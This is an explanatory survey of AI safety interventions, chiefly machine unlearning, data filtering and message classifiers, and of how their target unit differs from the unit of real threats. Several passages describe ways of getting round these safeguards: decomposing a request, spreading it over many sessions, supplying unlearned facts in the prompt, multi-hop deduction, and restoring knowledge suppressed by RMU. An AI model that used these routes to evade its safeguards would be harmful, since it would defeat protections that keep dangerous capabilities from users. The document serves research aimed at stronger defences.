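# Mismatch between the unit a safety intervention targets and the unit of the actual threat

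## What a safeguard acts on and what a threat consists of

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learns to continue text by training on a very large body of it. Training adjusts the model's parameters, billions of numbers that store whatever it learns. Because the training text covers most of what people write about, a capable model can help with harmful projects as well as useful ones, so developers add safeguards. They remove some passages from the training text, train the model to refuse certain requests, or use a second program to block suspicious messages before they reach the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a broad survey of evidence on the risks of general-purpose AI, rates such safeguards as useful but imperfect. One weakness it lists is that users can sometimes get a harmful answer by breaking a request into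 smaller steps.

Every safeguard targets something of a certain size, such as a phrase or a whole subject. What a person needs to cause harm also has a size. Someone who wants to make a poison, for example, needs an entire working procedure, which may not appear in full in any single sentence or message. When the two sizes differ, a safeguard can work exactly as designed and still leave the harm possible.

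The *unit of intervention* is the kind of thing a safeguard selects and changes, such as a fact, a document or a request. The *unit of threat* is the smallest thing someone must prevent to avert the harm, usually a completed task or an obtained capability. The *unit of evaluation* is the kind of thing a test counts, such as questions answered or messages blocked.

The unit a safeguard acts on, the unit used to measure its effect, and the unit of the threat can all differ, even in careful work. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained language models from scratch after removing documents about dual-use biology (biology with both legitimate and harmful uses) from the training text. They then tested the models on WMDP-Bio, a public set of four-option questions that subject experts wrote. So they acted on documents and measured the effect in questions answered correctly,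 while the threat is a person who gets far enough with a biological weapon to hurt people. They acknowledge this gap by calling what the questions measure "biothreat proxy knowledge".

### From tokens to deployed systems

*Tokens* are the smallest pieces of text a language model handles, each a word or part of one. A few tokens can affect what a model learns. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, recall that GPT-2, a model from 2019, was trained on English documents with occasional French phrases, and researchers could still get it to produce basic French. A *document* is the next size up, such as an English web page with a line of French in it. Anyone who wants to remove the French but can only remove whole documents has to discard the English around it too.

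A *fact* is one statement that a model can recall, often in the form of subject, relation and object, such as "Paris is the capital of France." *Position* (Yoon, Jun and No, 2026), a paper on terminology, uses this example and asks whether a model that has to forget it should also stop stating that the Eiffel Tower is in the capital of France. The boundary of the target is therefore unclear even for a single fact. A *topic* is a subject area with its own vocabulary and content, such as virology, and it contains many facts. *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025) targets the individual facts behind a set of WMDP questions, and estimates that full biological and cyber safety would require targeting orders of magnitude more facts.

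A *behavior* is a pattern in what a model does when prompted. One example is sycophancy, or flattering the user, as when a model praises a haiku without mentioning that it has the wrong number of syllables. The same behavior can occur across many topics, since a model can flatter a poet or a physicist, so the scale is not strictly ordered by size at this point.

A *capability* is the ability to complete a kind of task, using whatever knowledge and reasoning that takes. Yoon and colleagues imagine a developer who trained a model on worked solutions to mathematics problems without permission and now has to undo the effects of that training. Blocking the answers to those problems would be weak evidence of success if the model was still better at mathematics in general because of the training.

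The next unit above the capability is the *task spread over many requests*. Someone might put a plan together over a week of separate conversations, each about a piece that looks ordinary. *Magnet* (2026), a study of misuse across sessions, locates the harmful goal in the whole series and finds that checks on one session at a time miss it. The last unit is the *deployed system*, meaning the model together with its users, its tools and the place where it operates. The *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025) gives the example of a robot that spills water, which is a nuisance in a laboratory but more dangerous in the home of a person who needs assistance.

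### What each kind of safeguard selects

*Unlearning* changes a model after training so that it no longer has, or no longer shows, selected knowledge. The developer specifies this knowledge with a *forget set*, examples of what the model should lose, and usually also supplies a *retain set*, examples of what it should keep. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Barez, Fu and colleagues, 2025) describes the goal as a system that keeps nothing the forget examples demonstrate and performs as before on everything unrelated.

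*Training-data filtering* happens earlier. A classifier, a program that sorts items into categories, marks the training text that the model should not learn from. O'Brien and colleagues selected whole documents this way, while Rathi and Radford selected single tokens and left the rest of each document in place.

Refusal training acts on requests. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes OpenAI's traditional method, which trains a model to either answer a request in full or refuse it, depending on the intent the request appears to express.

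*Steering* leaves the parameters alone and intervenes while the model runs. As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, its activations. A *steering vector* is a direction in that space of numbers, and adding it makes some behavior more or less likely. The formula in *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026), an experiment on sycophancy, is

h′ = h + αv

where h is the activation at one layer, v is the vector, and the coefficient α sets both the strength and the direction of the push. A common recipe for v takes the average activation on flattering answers and subtracts the average on honest ones, so that a negative α reduces flattery. What this selects is whatever happened to separate the two sets of answers. Flattery is the intended difference, and the formula has no way of checking that it is the only one.

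*Message filters* are also classifiers, but they check traffic to and from a finished model, and the unit they check varies between designs. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes a filter that classifies each prompt as safe or unsafe and assigns it a policy category. The filter in its successor, *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026), classifies the response instead, because a harmless request can draw a harmful answer, while a request for arson techniques may draw only a refusal or an account of how investigators examine fires. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) widens the unit to the *exchange*, with a classifier that assesses an answer in the context of the conversation that led to it. Even a whole conversation may contain only part of a task, since someone can spread the task over a week of conversations.

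### Six facts and three steps

A small invented case makes the consequences exact. Suppose a harmful task has three steps, and two facts bear on each step, either of which is enough to carry it out. Call them 1a and 1b, 2a and 2b, 3a and 3b. The task is possible as long as the model has at least one fact from every pair:

(1a or 1b) and (2a or 2b) and (3a or 3b)

A developer tries two versions of unlearning and tests each with a quiz of six questions, one per fact.

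| | Facts removed | Facts left | Quiz score | Task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1a, 2a, 3a | 1b, 2b, 3b | 3 of 6 (50%) | possible |
| Model B | 1a, 1b | 2a, 2b, 3a, 3b | 4 of 6 (67%) | blocked |

Model B is safer, even though it has the higher score. A developer who ranks the two by how much they have forgotten will release Model A, which can still do everything the developer was worried about. Model A has also lost three facts, compared with two for Model B, so if the facts have good uses, it has given up more useful knowledge without becoming any safer. If the questions had four options, blind guessing would raise the expected scores to 62.5% for Model A and 75% for Model B, so the ranking would stay the same.

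The quiz is still informative when scores are very low or very high. A score of 33% or lower guarantees safety here, because removing four of the six facts must take out at least one complete pair. A score of 83% or higher guarantees that the task is still possible. Scores in between, which both models have, are inconclusive. For example, there are 20 ways to remove three facts and score 50%, of which 12 take out a complete pair and block the task and 8 do not.

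The fault is easy to miss because the test fits the intervention so well. The developer removed facts and counted facts correctly. But the threat is a completed task, which is blocked by the loss of a pair.

The example assumes that nobody supplies a missing fact, that the model cannot deduce one from the facts it still has, and that the list is complete, since a third way of doing step 1 would make the task possible again. The first assumption is a strong one. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models, which lacked the dangerous knowledge, could still use it when it was supplied in the prompt, for instance by a search tool. If a user gives Model B fact 1a, Model B is as dangerous as Model A.

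Whether anyone will do so depends on circumstances outside the model. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), which draws on the history of engineering disasters, argues that only whole systems of people and machines can be safe, and that claims about a component without its context of use are meaningless. That seems too strong. Removing both facts of step 1 changes a component, and it stops the task for every user who lacks those facts and cannot get them elsewhere. The argument is right, though, that nobody can tell from the model alone how many such users there are.

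### Five mismatches in unlearning

*Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024), written for lawyers and policymakers as well as engineers, describes five mismatches between what people want from unlearning and what it delivers. Only some of these are mismatches of unit, and the paper does not separate them from the rest.

Their list depends on a distinction between removal and suppression. *Removal* means producing a model that the selected training data did not influence. The surest way is to retrain from scratch without those data, which is often too expensive for today's models. *Suppression* means making certain outputs less likely, through further training or a filter around the model.

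The first mismatch is that suppressing information is not a substitute for removing it. A model may stop stating information that its parameters still hold, and the information may come out some other way. This mismatch concerns where the change is made, not the unit it targets. A developer can suppress exactly the record that a law requires the company to delete and still fail to comply, because the model's parameters still hold the record.

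Conversely, removing information from the training data does not guarantee that it is suppressed in the model's outputs. Here the units differ, because a developer removes specific examples but is worried about something more general that they express. For instance, even after a developer deletes a phone number from the training data, a model that has learned what phone numbers look like may still produce it.

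In the longer example from Bogen and colleagues, a company wants an image generator that cannot draw Spiderman, so it retrains the generator without any copyrighted picture of him. That target may well be *under-inclusive*, meaning that it leaves part of the threat untouched. The data still contains photographs of people in Spiderman costumes, and the model can generalize from those and from much else. The company could instead remove everything to do with comic books, spiders, the colors red and blue, and the human form. That might work, but it is *over-inclusive*, meaning that it removes harmless things along with the threat. The same choice comes up in safety. A high school chemistry course contains enough to derive the formulas of toxic molecules, but nobody wants a model without high school chemistry.

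A safeguard with the wrong target can both miss the threat and block legitimate uses. A filter for Spiderman could miss the costumes and still block a lawful parody. Removing three facts from Model A did nothing against the threat, and if those facts had good uses, it also took those uses away from everyone else.

*We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) formalizes the difference between examples and what they illustrate. Let D be the training data, S the forget set, and S-full the set of all examples in D of the behavior or concept that S illustrates. Let A(D) be the model trained on D. *Untraining* aims to match A(D − S), the model trained without those particular examples. *Unlearning*, in the paper's narrower sense, aims to match A(D − S-full), the model trained without any example of that behavior or concept.

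One illustration uses a data set of shapes, with two circles and a star as the forget set. Many other circles remain in the data, but few other stars. After perfect untraining, the model gets the star wrong but still gets the two circles right, because it learns the same thing from the remaining circles. The method has still met its goal, which was only to remove the influence of those three examples.

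In practice the two goals coincide only when the forget set contains every instance, and nobody can list every instance of a dangerous behavior. The definition also has a limit, which Triantafillou and colleagues acknowledge. A general capability such as edge detection (finding outlines in an image) may arise from so many kinds of example that no natural S-full exists. Facts and concepts correspond at least roughly to some portion of the data, but capabilities often don't, and it is then unclear what a model without the capability should resemble.

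Researchers also disagree about the vocabulary. Yoon and colleagues want to reserve the word "unlearning" for deleting the influence of a precisely specified set of data. Triantafillou and colleagues call that "untraining" and use "unlearning" for the other side of the distinction. Many papers still use "unlearning" for both, and for suppression too.

The third mismatch is between a model and its outputs. Testers usually judge unlearning by prompting the model and reading the answers. Bogen and colleagues imagine a company that removes one person's records and retrains the model. A user then enters some public details about that person, and the model infers the person's state of health from what it learned from the records of similar people. Part of this problem is the first mismatch again, the difference between what parameters hold and what appears on a screen. The rest is a mismatch in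 the unit of evaluation, since a test covers only the prompts the testers chose, while the promise of unlearning covers every prompt anyone might write.

The fourth mismatch, between outputs and their uses, is the widest on the list and probably matters most for safety. A user might have a recipe for a toxic molecule from another source but not understand one reaction in it, which the model then explains. The explanation is innocuous by itself and might appear in any textbook, but it gives the user the missing piece. The unit of threat here is larger than anything the model contains or produces, because part of it is what the user already knows.

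The fifth mismatch is side effects. Unlearning tends to change things that nobody targeted. Some of this comes from the choice of unit, since unlearning too broad a target also removes harmless material. But Bogen and colleagues also point out that removing a chosen set of facts can change a model's answers about seemingly unrelated ones. A target of exactly the right size would not prevent this, because a model does not store its facts in separate places as a database does.

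## Unlearning single facts that can be deduced from other facts

Even in a database, deleting a fact may not be enough to hide it, because some facts follow from others. Suppose a family register records that Anna's husband is Ben, that Carl's father is Ben, and that Anna's child is Carl. If a clerk deletes the entry about Anna's child, a reader can still infer it from the other two. The same can happen with a language model that learned all three facts and then unlearned only one.

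Researchers write such facts as triples of subject, relation and object: (Anna, husband, Ben), (Carl, father, Ben) and (Anna, child, Carl). The *logical rule* connecting these three is that if X's husband is Y and Z's father is Y, then X's child is Z. (Stepchildren are exceptions, but we assume for now that the rule always holds.) The *deductive closure* of a set of facts consists of those facts and everything that can be derived from them by applying the rules repeatedly until they yield nothing new.

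*Deep unlearning*, a standard that researchers proposed in 2024, defines success by the closure. Let K be the facts a model knows, R the rules, and U the facts that an unlearning method removes. Ω(K − U, R) is then the closure of the facts that remain. The method has deeply unlearned a target fact k if

k ∉ Ω(K − U, R)

which means that k does not follow from anything the model still knows. Ordinary or *superficial* unlearning only requires that k itself is gone.

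### More than one way to cut off a fact

To deeply unlearn who Anna's child is, a developer has to remove that fact and at least one of the two facts that together imply it. Removing the child and husband facts works, and so does removing the child and father facts. Each pair is a *minimal deep unlearning set* because removing both facts stops the model from recalling or deducing the target, and removing only one does not. There is no logical reason to prefer one pair over the other.

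Minimal sets can also differ in size. Suppose the model knows a fourth fact, (Ben, wife, Anna), from which it can deduce the husband fact. Removing only the child and husband facts then no longer works, and the minimal sets become {child, father} and {child, husband, wife}. In the large synthetic family tree that the 2024 researchers built, they could find between 6 and 17 minimal sets for more than half of the target facts. Deeply unlearning a single fact could mean losing more than ten facts.

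They scored methods with two formulas, in which U* stands for a minimal deep unlearning set:

recall = the maximum, over all U*, of |U ∩ U*| / |U*|

accuracy = |(K − U*) − U| / |K − U*|

Recall is the share of a minimal set that the method removed, using whichever minimal set gives the highest share. Accuracy is the share of facts outside that same set that the model still knows. So a method loses accuracy only for removing facts it didn't have to remove.

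In the four-fact family, a method that removes the child and husband facts has removed half of {child, father} and two thirds of {child, husband, wife}. Its recall is therefore 67%. Its accuracy is 100%, since the one fact outside the larger set, Carl's father, is intact. Despite these scores, anyone can still deduce Anna's child. Only a recall of 100% rules that out. Recall gives partial credit even though a method either blocks the deduction or doesn't, as the quiz did in the example of six facts and three steps. The current version of the benchmark, Eval-DU, adds a separate success metric.

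### The 2024 experiment

The synthetic data set contained 48 rules and 700 facts about 100 fictitious people, 400 about family relationships and 300 about birth years, birthplaces and jobs. No model could have read about these people before, so the researchers first trained four models until they had memorized the facts. The largest was Llama 3 8B, a small model by current standards. The researchers then chose 55 family facts and tried to remove them one at a time.

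They tested four methods. Gradient ascent runs training in reverse, making the original answer less likely. Negative preference optimization does much the same but keeps the model from drifting too far from its original state. The task vector method trains a copy of the model until it overfits to the target fact, then subtracts the resulting change from the original parameters. "Who's Harry Potter", named after its first use, also trains such a copy but uses it to adjust next-word probabilities.

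No method reached 80% on both recall and accuracy with any of the models. Gradient ascent on Llama 2 7B came closest. At a recall of at least 80%, removing one fact about one person left the model with an average of 77% of the facts it should have kept. When only the target fact had to be removed, gradient ascent did so without much loss. The methods could remove a fact, but they either left it deducible from other facts or also removed many that the model should have kept.

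Unlearning did the most damage to facts closely related to the target. On the two Llama models, gradient ascent at the same level of recall preserved more than 80% of the biographical facts but only about 60% of the facts about families. This may be because related facts share more of the model's parameters, though the experiment did not test this.

### When a missing fact is one step in a longer question

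Deep unlearning works backward from a target fact to the facts that imply it. Researchers can also work forward and test whether a model can still use a fact it has supposedly lost. *Breaking Chains* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2024) did this with *multi-hop* questions, which require two or more facts in sequence, such as "What is the birthplace of Tesla's CEO?" A model that no longer knows who runs Tesla should be unable to answer that question.

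After single facts were unlearned, models could often still answer multi-hop questions that depended on them. Choi and colleagues used negative preference optimization to unlearn single facts from Llama 3.1 8B, while training it on other facts to preserve them. The share of the targeted facts that they could extract with direct questions fell from 99.2% to 66.8%, but the share for multi-hop questions that depended on those facts fell only from 98.1% to 90.0%. With Phi-3.5-mini, a smaller model, the share fell from 89.1% to 36.6% for direct questions and rose from 81.4% to 88.5% for multi-hop ones.

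Some of those answers may not have needed the missing fact. Before any unlearning, Llama placed the French sports team Castres Olympique in the United Kingdom, but still correctly answered that the team's continent was Europe. There are only a few continents, so a correct final answer is weak evidence that the model knows every fact needed to deduce it.

Choi and colleagues also proposed a remedy that splits a question into its parts and refuses to answer if the unlearned model assigns a low probability to any intermediate answer. This reduced the 90.0% to 7.4%, but it also lowered the result on multi-hop questions that the model was supposed to keep answering, from 95.4% to 86.2%. They acknowledge that the method suppresses the knowledge rather than erasing it.

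### Six kinds of reasoning

Chains are only one way of putting facts together. Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Leak-Resistant Unlearning*, built a benchmark with six:

- A *chain* runs from one fact to the next, for instance from a person's citizenship to a country and from there to a continent.
- *Rule application* combines a general rule with a case. If every Seeker in Quidditch has to catch the Snitch, and Harry Potter is a Seeker, then he has to catch it.
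- An *alias* question uses another name for the same thing, such as Lily Evans for Lily Potter.
- A *shared property* question is about what two things have in common. Harry's owl Hedwig and Ron's pet Pigwidgeon, for example, are both owls.
- *Elimination* rules out one candidate and leaves another.
- *Contrapositive* reasoning runs a rule backward. If all students of a teacher learn advanced magic and someone does not learn it, that person is not a student of that teacher.

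The original models did not find all of these equally easy, so Qian and colleagues measured the change relative to each model's starting point:

forget quality = 1 − (accuracy after unlearning / accuracy before unlearning)

If accuracy falls from 80% to 20%, forget quality is 75%. A negative value means that the model became better at those questions after unlearning. They tested six unlearning methods on three models, the largest of which was Qwen3-32B, from the Chinese company Alibaba. These are some of their results for Llama 3.1 8B, in percent:

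| Method | Direct | Chain | Contrapositive | Elimination | Alias | Rule | Shared property |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 72.0 | 82.8 | 88.6 | 33.3 | 69.1 | 76.7 | 74.7 |
| Task vector | 59.0 | 63.5 | 27.6 | 34.9 | 39.8 | 52.7 | 69.4 |
| Representation misdirection | 22.0 | 33.0 | 10.6 | 81.3 | 81.6 | 6.8 | 87.9 |
| Attention shifting | 5.8 | −16.3 | −43.9 | 71.0 | 61.5 | −54.8 | 72.5 |

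Representation misdirection disturbs the model's activations on the material it should forget, and attention shifting reduces the model's attention to the important words in that material.

The task vector method scores 63.5 on chains and 27.6 on contrapositive questions. Testing it only with direct questions and chains, as earlier benchmarks mostly did, would have made it seem about twice as effective as it was on contrapositive questions. Gradient ascent does best on contrapositive questions and worst on elimination, so testers can't rely on a single hardest kind of question to replace all the others.

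Direct questions can also understate a method's effect. After attention shifting, Llama did almost as well as before on direct questions, for a forget quality of only 5.8, but its forget quality for shared properties was 72.5. On Qwen3-14B, gradient ascent scored 29.3 on direct questions and 84.0 on contrapositive ones. The higher scores don't show the true amount of forgetting, because a model that can still state a fact when asked has not forgotten it. More likely, the method damaged the model's ability to handle certain forms of question. This damage need not involve a general loss of reasoning ability, since Llama kept 99.2% of its score on a broad reasoning test after representation misdirection.

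Low scores are ambiguous too. One contrapositive example in the benchmark states the rule about Dumbledore's students in the question itself, so a model could answer it by logic without remembering the novels. Human annotators rated the questions highly, but they checked whether each one broke down correctly into simpler questions. If many contrapositive questions contain their own premises, the 27.6 is weaker evidence of surviving knowledge than it seems. Still, the variation between structures is too large and too widespread for this problem to explain all of it.

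### What happens to the facts nearby

A method can pass all of these tests by making the model useless, so a benchmark also has to check what the model should have kept. *GONE* (Dahal, Balasubramaniam and Xiong, 2026) uses real facts from two public databases, Wikidata and ConceptNet. For each fact to be forgotten, it includes direct, reworded, reversed and multi-hop questions, plus a question about another fact on the same subject. For example, a model that has to forget that Einstein won the Nobel Prize should still know that he was a physicist.

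The forgetting score is 1 minus the overlap between the model's answer and the correct one. With negative preference optimization, Llama 3 8B reached 0.635 on direct questions but only 0.209 on reversed ones, compared with 0.096 before unlearning. Prompting the model to say it did not know the answer gave a perfect 1.000 on direct questions. But this instruction was far too broad, since the model refused 71.5% of the time and its score on other facts about the same subjects fell from 0.728 to 0.273.

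The retention scores probably reflect how the model phrases its answers as well as what it knows, because the measure counts overlapping words. Negative preference optimization raised the score on those other facts from 0.728 to 0.938, even though unlearning is very unlikely to have taught the model more about Einstein.

Dahal and colleagues also deliberately chose retained facts with no close connection to the forgotten one, so that the model could not use them to reconstruct it. Their own method, which trains the model to preserve a set of related facts while it suppresses the target, scored 0.698 on these retained facts, close to the original 0.728. On RWKU, an older benchmark that does not separate neighboring facts from the target in this way, the same method cut accuracy on neighboring facts from 90.7% to 57.7%. They attribute the drop to neighbors that are entangled with the target.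 Deep unlearning is most likely to damage these entangled facts, and GONE's retained set largely leaves them out.

Wei, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, criticized earlier work for assuming that a model either knows a fact or doesn't, and for overlooking the links between facts. They added the model's confidence in each fact to the evaluation. Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, use confidence to decide what to remove. They define the strength of a path of deduction as the model's confidence in the path's least certain fact. If a model is 90% sure that Arthur Weasley is Ron's father and 40% sure that he is Ginny's, the path to the conclusion that Ron and Ginny are siblings has a strength of 40%.

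To break a path, it is enough to remove one fact on it. Wang and colleagues search the model for paths to the target and then compute a *minimum cut*, the cheapest set of facts that breaks every path they found, where the cost of a fact is the model's confidence in it. This is a way of choosing between the alternative minimal sets. They compared it with removing only the target and with removing every supporting fact, for 100 facts from the Harry Potter books. The models, Qwen3.5-27B and Google's Gemma4-31B, were much larger than those of 2024. With negative preference optimization and a retain set, the results were:

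| Facts removed | Qwen: paths weakened | Qwen: nearby facts kept | Gemma: paths weakened | Gemma: nearby facts kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target only | 0.555 | 0.948 | 0.387 | 0.926 |
| Target and all supporting facts | 0.947 | 0.613 | 0.999 | 0.196 |
| Target and minimum cut | 0.883 | 0.891 | 0.583 | 0.844 |

Removing all the supporting facts from Gemma broke nearly every deduction path but also destroyed most of the model's related knowledge. Removing only the minimum cut did far less damage but left many of the paths usable. On Qwen, the minimum cut did well at both breaking paths and preserving related knowledge. The 2024 trade-off now looks less severe, although the two experiments used different measures.

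The improvement is smaller than the table suggests, for three reasons. First, the score for weakened paths is an average, and one intact path is enough to recover a fact. Second, the search missed many paths. On Gemma it found 1,376 valid ones, while a search of a reference graph built from the books found 2,794. Third, the "nearby facts" exclude the supporting facts themselves, so if the model forgets who Ron's father is, that does not count as damage. The method also became less effective with more targets. On Qwen, the average score for weakened paths fell from 0.99 with 50 targets to 0.73 with 200.

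### Did anyone ask for this much?

One could object that deep unlearning sets the wrong goal, because a person who asks a company to forget one fact has not asked it to forget everything that implies that fact. Choi and colleagues raise this problem themselves, noting that if all knowledge is connected, removing whatever leads to a forgotten fact could have catastrophic consequences for the model. They leave open how many hops a developer should remove.

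The objection is strongest for privacy. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* traces part of the interest in unlearning to the "right to be forgotten" in European data protection law, which technical experts and policymakers have hoped to implement through unlearning since about 2016. Suppose Anna asks a company to delete the fact that Carl is her child. The smaller minimal set, {child, father}, would also remove the fact that Ben is Carl's father, though neither Ben nor Carl has asked for a deletion. The larger set, {child, husband, wife}, would remove only facts about Anna and her marriage. A method that minimizes the number of facts removed would choose the wrong set here, and one that goes by the model's confidence would choose the right one only by luck. The choice should depend on whom the facts are about, which none of these formulas include.

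But whether the closure matters depends on what Anna wants. If she only wants her record deleted, the closure is irrelevant. If she is hiding from a violent former partner and wants nobody to find out that she has a child, deleting the record doesn't help her if people can still deduce the answer from other facts. Two people could therefore send identically worded requests and need different closures.

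For safety, the objection is much weaker, because there the purpose is to stop somebody from doing something. If a dangerous fact follows easily from what a model still knows, its removal has achieved very little. In fact the closure in the 2024 definition is too small for this purpose, since it leaves out what the user already knows. If T is a harmful task and E is the user's own knowledge, the condition should be closer to

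T ∉ Ω((K − U) ∪ E, R)

where T counts as derivable once the available facts are enough to complete the task. In another respect this demands less than deep unlearning does. A developer does not have to deeply unlearn every fact on a list of hazards, only enough of them to block the task, as in the example where losing both facts for a single step was sufficient.

Both versions ignore the difficulty of deduction. Before any unlearning, Llama 3.1 8B answered 82.9% of the direct questions in Qian and colleagues' benchmark but only 65.8% of the multi-hop ones, so it often failed to draw conclusions that were within the closure. This failure does little to protect Anna, since anyone can ask about her husband and Carl's father separately and combine the answers. With a technical procedure, combining the pieces may be the hard part, in which case the closure would overstate the danger from a novice,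 though perhaps not from an expert.

A harder problem for safety is finding the rules. The 2024 researchers could write down 48 rules because they were working with relationships in invented families. Nobody has such a list for virology, where getting from one fact to another may take judgment or an experiment. A developer who doesn't know which facts support a dangerous one cannot compute a minimal set of facts to unlearn, and may have little choice but to target the whole subject.

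## Unlearning a topic in order to remove a capability

A developer who targets a whole subject doesn't have to list its dangerous facts and the rules that connect them. The developer collects documents about the subject as a forget set and relies on the unlearning method to generalize to everything similar. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) did this for hazardous biology, using scientific papers, and for cybersecurity, using material from GitHub. Its method, *representation misdirection for unlearning* (RMU), is still a common point of comparison, for instance in *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026).

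The forget set describes a topic, but the purpose was to remove a capability, that of helping people build weapons or attack computer systems. Li and colleagues warned that with the wrong target, "we will either delete too little or too much information."

### How representation misdirection works

RMU continues the training of a finished model. At one fairly early layer, it pushes the activations on forget-set text toward a random vector and holds the activations on other text in place. Training minimizes the sum of two terms:

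L = α_f · E‖z_f − c·u‖² + α_r · E‖z_r − z_r,original‖²

The first term is the *forget loss*, in which z_f is the model's current activation on forget-set text, u is a random vector of length 1 that stays fixed throughout training, and c sets how far away the target lies. The second term is the *retain loss*, in which z_r is the current activation on retain-set text and z_r,original is the unmodified model's activation on the same text. The double bars denote distance, E is an average over the texts, and the two α values set the relative weight of forgetting and retaining.

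Suppose an activation had two numbers instead of thousands, and c·u was (6, 8). A forget-set word with the activation (1, 2) would have a forget loss of 5² + 6² = 61, and training would reduce it by moving the activation toward (6, 8). If a retain-set word's activation had drifted from (2, 1) to (2, 2), its retain loss would be 1, and training would move the activation back toward (2, 1).

Neither term refers to a capability or even a fact. All forget-set text gets the same target, whether it explains how to make a virus more dangerous or how to treat patients. The model's later layers then receive a meaningless vector, so the model answers hazardous questions with gibberish.

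The target was less arbitrary in an early version of the method. Li and colleagues picked keywords such as "bioterrorism" and "penetration testing", told the model that it was a novice or an expert in each, and used the difference between the resulting activations as the direction of the push. That version was explicitly based on vocabulary, which can also describe legitimate work. Penetration testers, for example, look for weaknesses in computer systems with the owner's permission.

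Unlearning a topic can also change a model's behavior, depending on the choice of target. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) replaced RMU's random vector with a direction associated with truth. The resulting models unlearned the hazardous material and also became more truthful on a separate test.

*LLM Unlearning Benchmarks are Weak Measures of Progress* (Thaker, Hu and colleagues, 2024) lists these scores for Zephyr-7B, a small open model, before and after RMU. The first two rows are from WMDP, the question set that Li and colleagues wrote as a stand-in for hazardous knowledge, and the others are from MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. Random guessing would score 25%.

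| Questions | Before (%) | After RMU (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Hazardous biology | 63.7 | 31.2 |
| Hazardous cybersecurity | 44.0 | 28.2 |
| College biology | 68.1 | 63.2 |
| Virology | 52.4 | 25.9 |
| College computer science | 50.0 | 49.0 |
| Computer security | 65.0 | 45.0 |
| All of MMLU | 58.1 | 57.1 |

RMU was over-inclusive in virology and computer security, as one might expect from a method that targets topics. MMLU's questions on both subjects are introductory, yet the virology score fell almost to chance and the computer security score fell 20 points. The MMLU average fell by only one point, but this overstates RMU's precision because most of the subjects it covers are far from biology and computing.

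### Why a topic's vocabulary can act as a trigger

To minimize both losses, a model only needs to tell forget-set text from retain-set text. Li and colleagues made this easy by using general Wikipedia articles as the retain set. They had collected ordinary biology and computing texts for this purpose, but found that the method worked better with text very unlike the forget set. The two losses pull an everyday word's activation in opposite directions because the word occurs in both sets, but a technical term like "SARS-CoV-2" occurs mostly in the forget set, so the retain loss does little to counter the forget loss. The model may therefore learn to react to the term itself, whatever the question is about.

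*Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (Dang, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) compares this to a *backdoor*, a hidden association that an attacker plants during training so that a certain word makes the model misbehave. Unlearning has the same effect unintentionally. Words in the forget set become triggers for the random vector, even when they appear in a harmless question.

Their analysis predicts that a larger c, which moves the target farther away, makes a stray trigger word more disruptive. When they trained models with different values of c and inserted such a word into general-knowledge questions, accuracy fell as c rose, as predicted. This is a problem for developers who apply RMU at a deeper layer, because earlier work found that unlearning there needs a larger c to be effective.

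If a trigger word only adds noise, the knowledge may still be in the model. *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*, an informal 2024 note cited by Barez and colleagues, attributes much of RMU's effect to injected noise. The note is based on a few days' work with one model, Zephyr-7B. On hazardous prompts, the RMU model's activations suddenly grew larger at the layer where the method had been applied. Removing the noise restored about 71% of the lost score in hazardous biology and about 45% in cybersecurity. Based on the scores in the table, the biology result would rise from 31% to roughly 54%.

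The word "mostly" in the title fits biology better than cybersecurity, where more than half of the loss remained. Even in biology, one of the restored answers was fluent but wrong. So RMU made some knowledge harder to reach, but it also hid a good deal that was still accessible. Li and colleagues had tested the early version of their method with *linear probes*, simple classifiers that try to read the correct answer from a model's activations. Because the probes did only slightly better than guessing, Li and colleagues concluded that the method was not merely hiding information, a conclusion that now looks too strong for RMU.

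Suppressed knowledge also often returns after light further training. *Existing Large Language Model unlearning evaluations are inconclusive*, by Feng, Xu and colleagues, points out that some tests of this add substantial new information to the model. A model that answers correctly afterward may have just learned the answer, so it is uncertain how often suppressed knowledge returns.

### Questions that mix the two sets

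Researchers usually test forgetting with one set of questions and retention with another. Some real questions don't clearly belong to either set. Hu, Kale and colleagues (2025) created a benchmark, BLUR, to test such overlaps. They ask what a model should do with a question about Botox as a migraine treatment. Botox is a common medicine, but its active ingredient, botulinum toxin, is also a potential weapon.

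Thaker and colleagues had begun to explore this problem in 2024 with TOFU, a data set about invented authors. They put two questions in one query, one about an author the model was supposed to forget and one about an author it was supposed to remember. A model retrained without the first author behaved as it should, making up an answer about that author and answering correctly about the other. Unlearned models mostly treated both questions the same way. After preference optimization, which trains a model to prefer "I don't know" to the forbidden answer, the model refused to answer either question. ECO, a method that uses a classifier to detect queries about the material to be forgotten, wrongly classified the whole query as harmless, and the model answered both questions.

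The first model was over-inclusive and the second under-inclusive, and both treated the whole query as the unit instead of each question. Gradient ascent was much steadier. Its answers about remembered authors were about as good when questions were asked in pairs as when they were asked alone, though they were worse to begin with than the other two methods' answers.

Hu and colleagues extended the test to more data sets and scored each answer by how much of the original model's answer it contained. After gradient ascent, the score for retained questions about fiction fell from 0.311 to 0.142 when each was paired with a question about Harry Potter. For college-level questions paired with questions about hazardous biology or chemistry, it fell from 0.234 to 0.056. None of the unlearning methods performed well on this test, including negative preference optimization and SCRUB.

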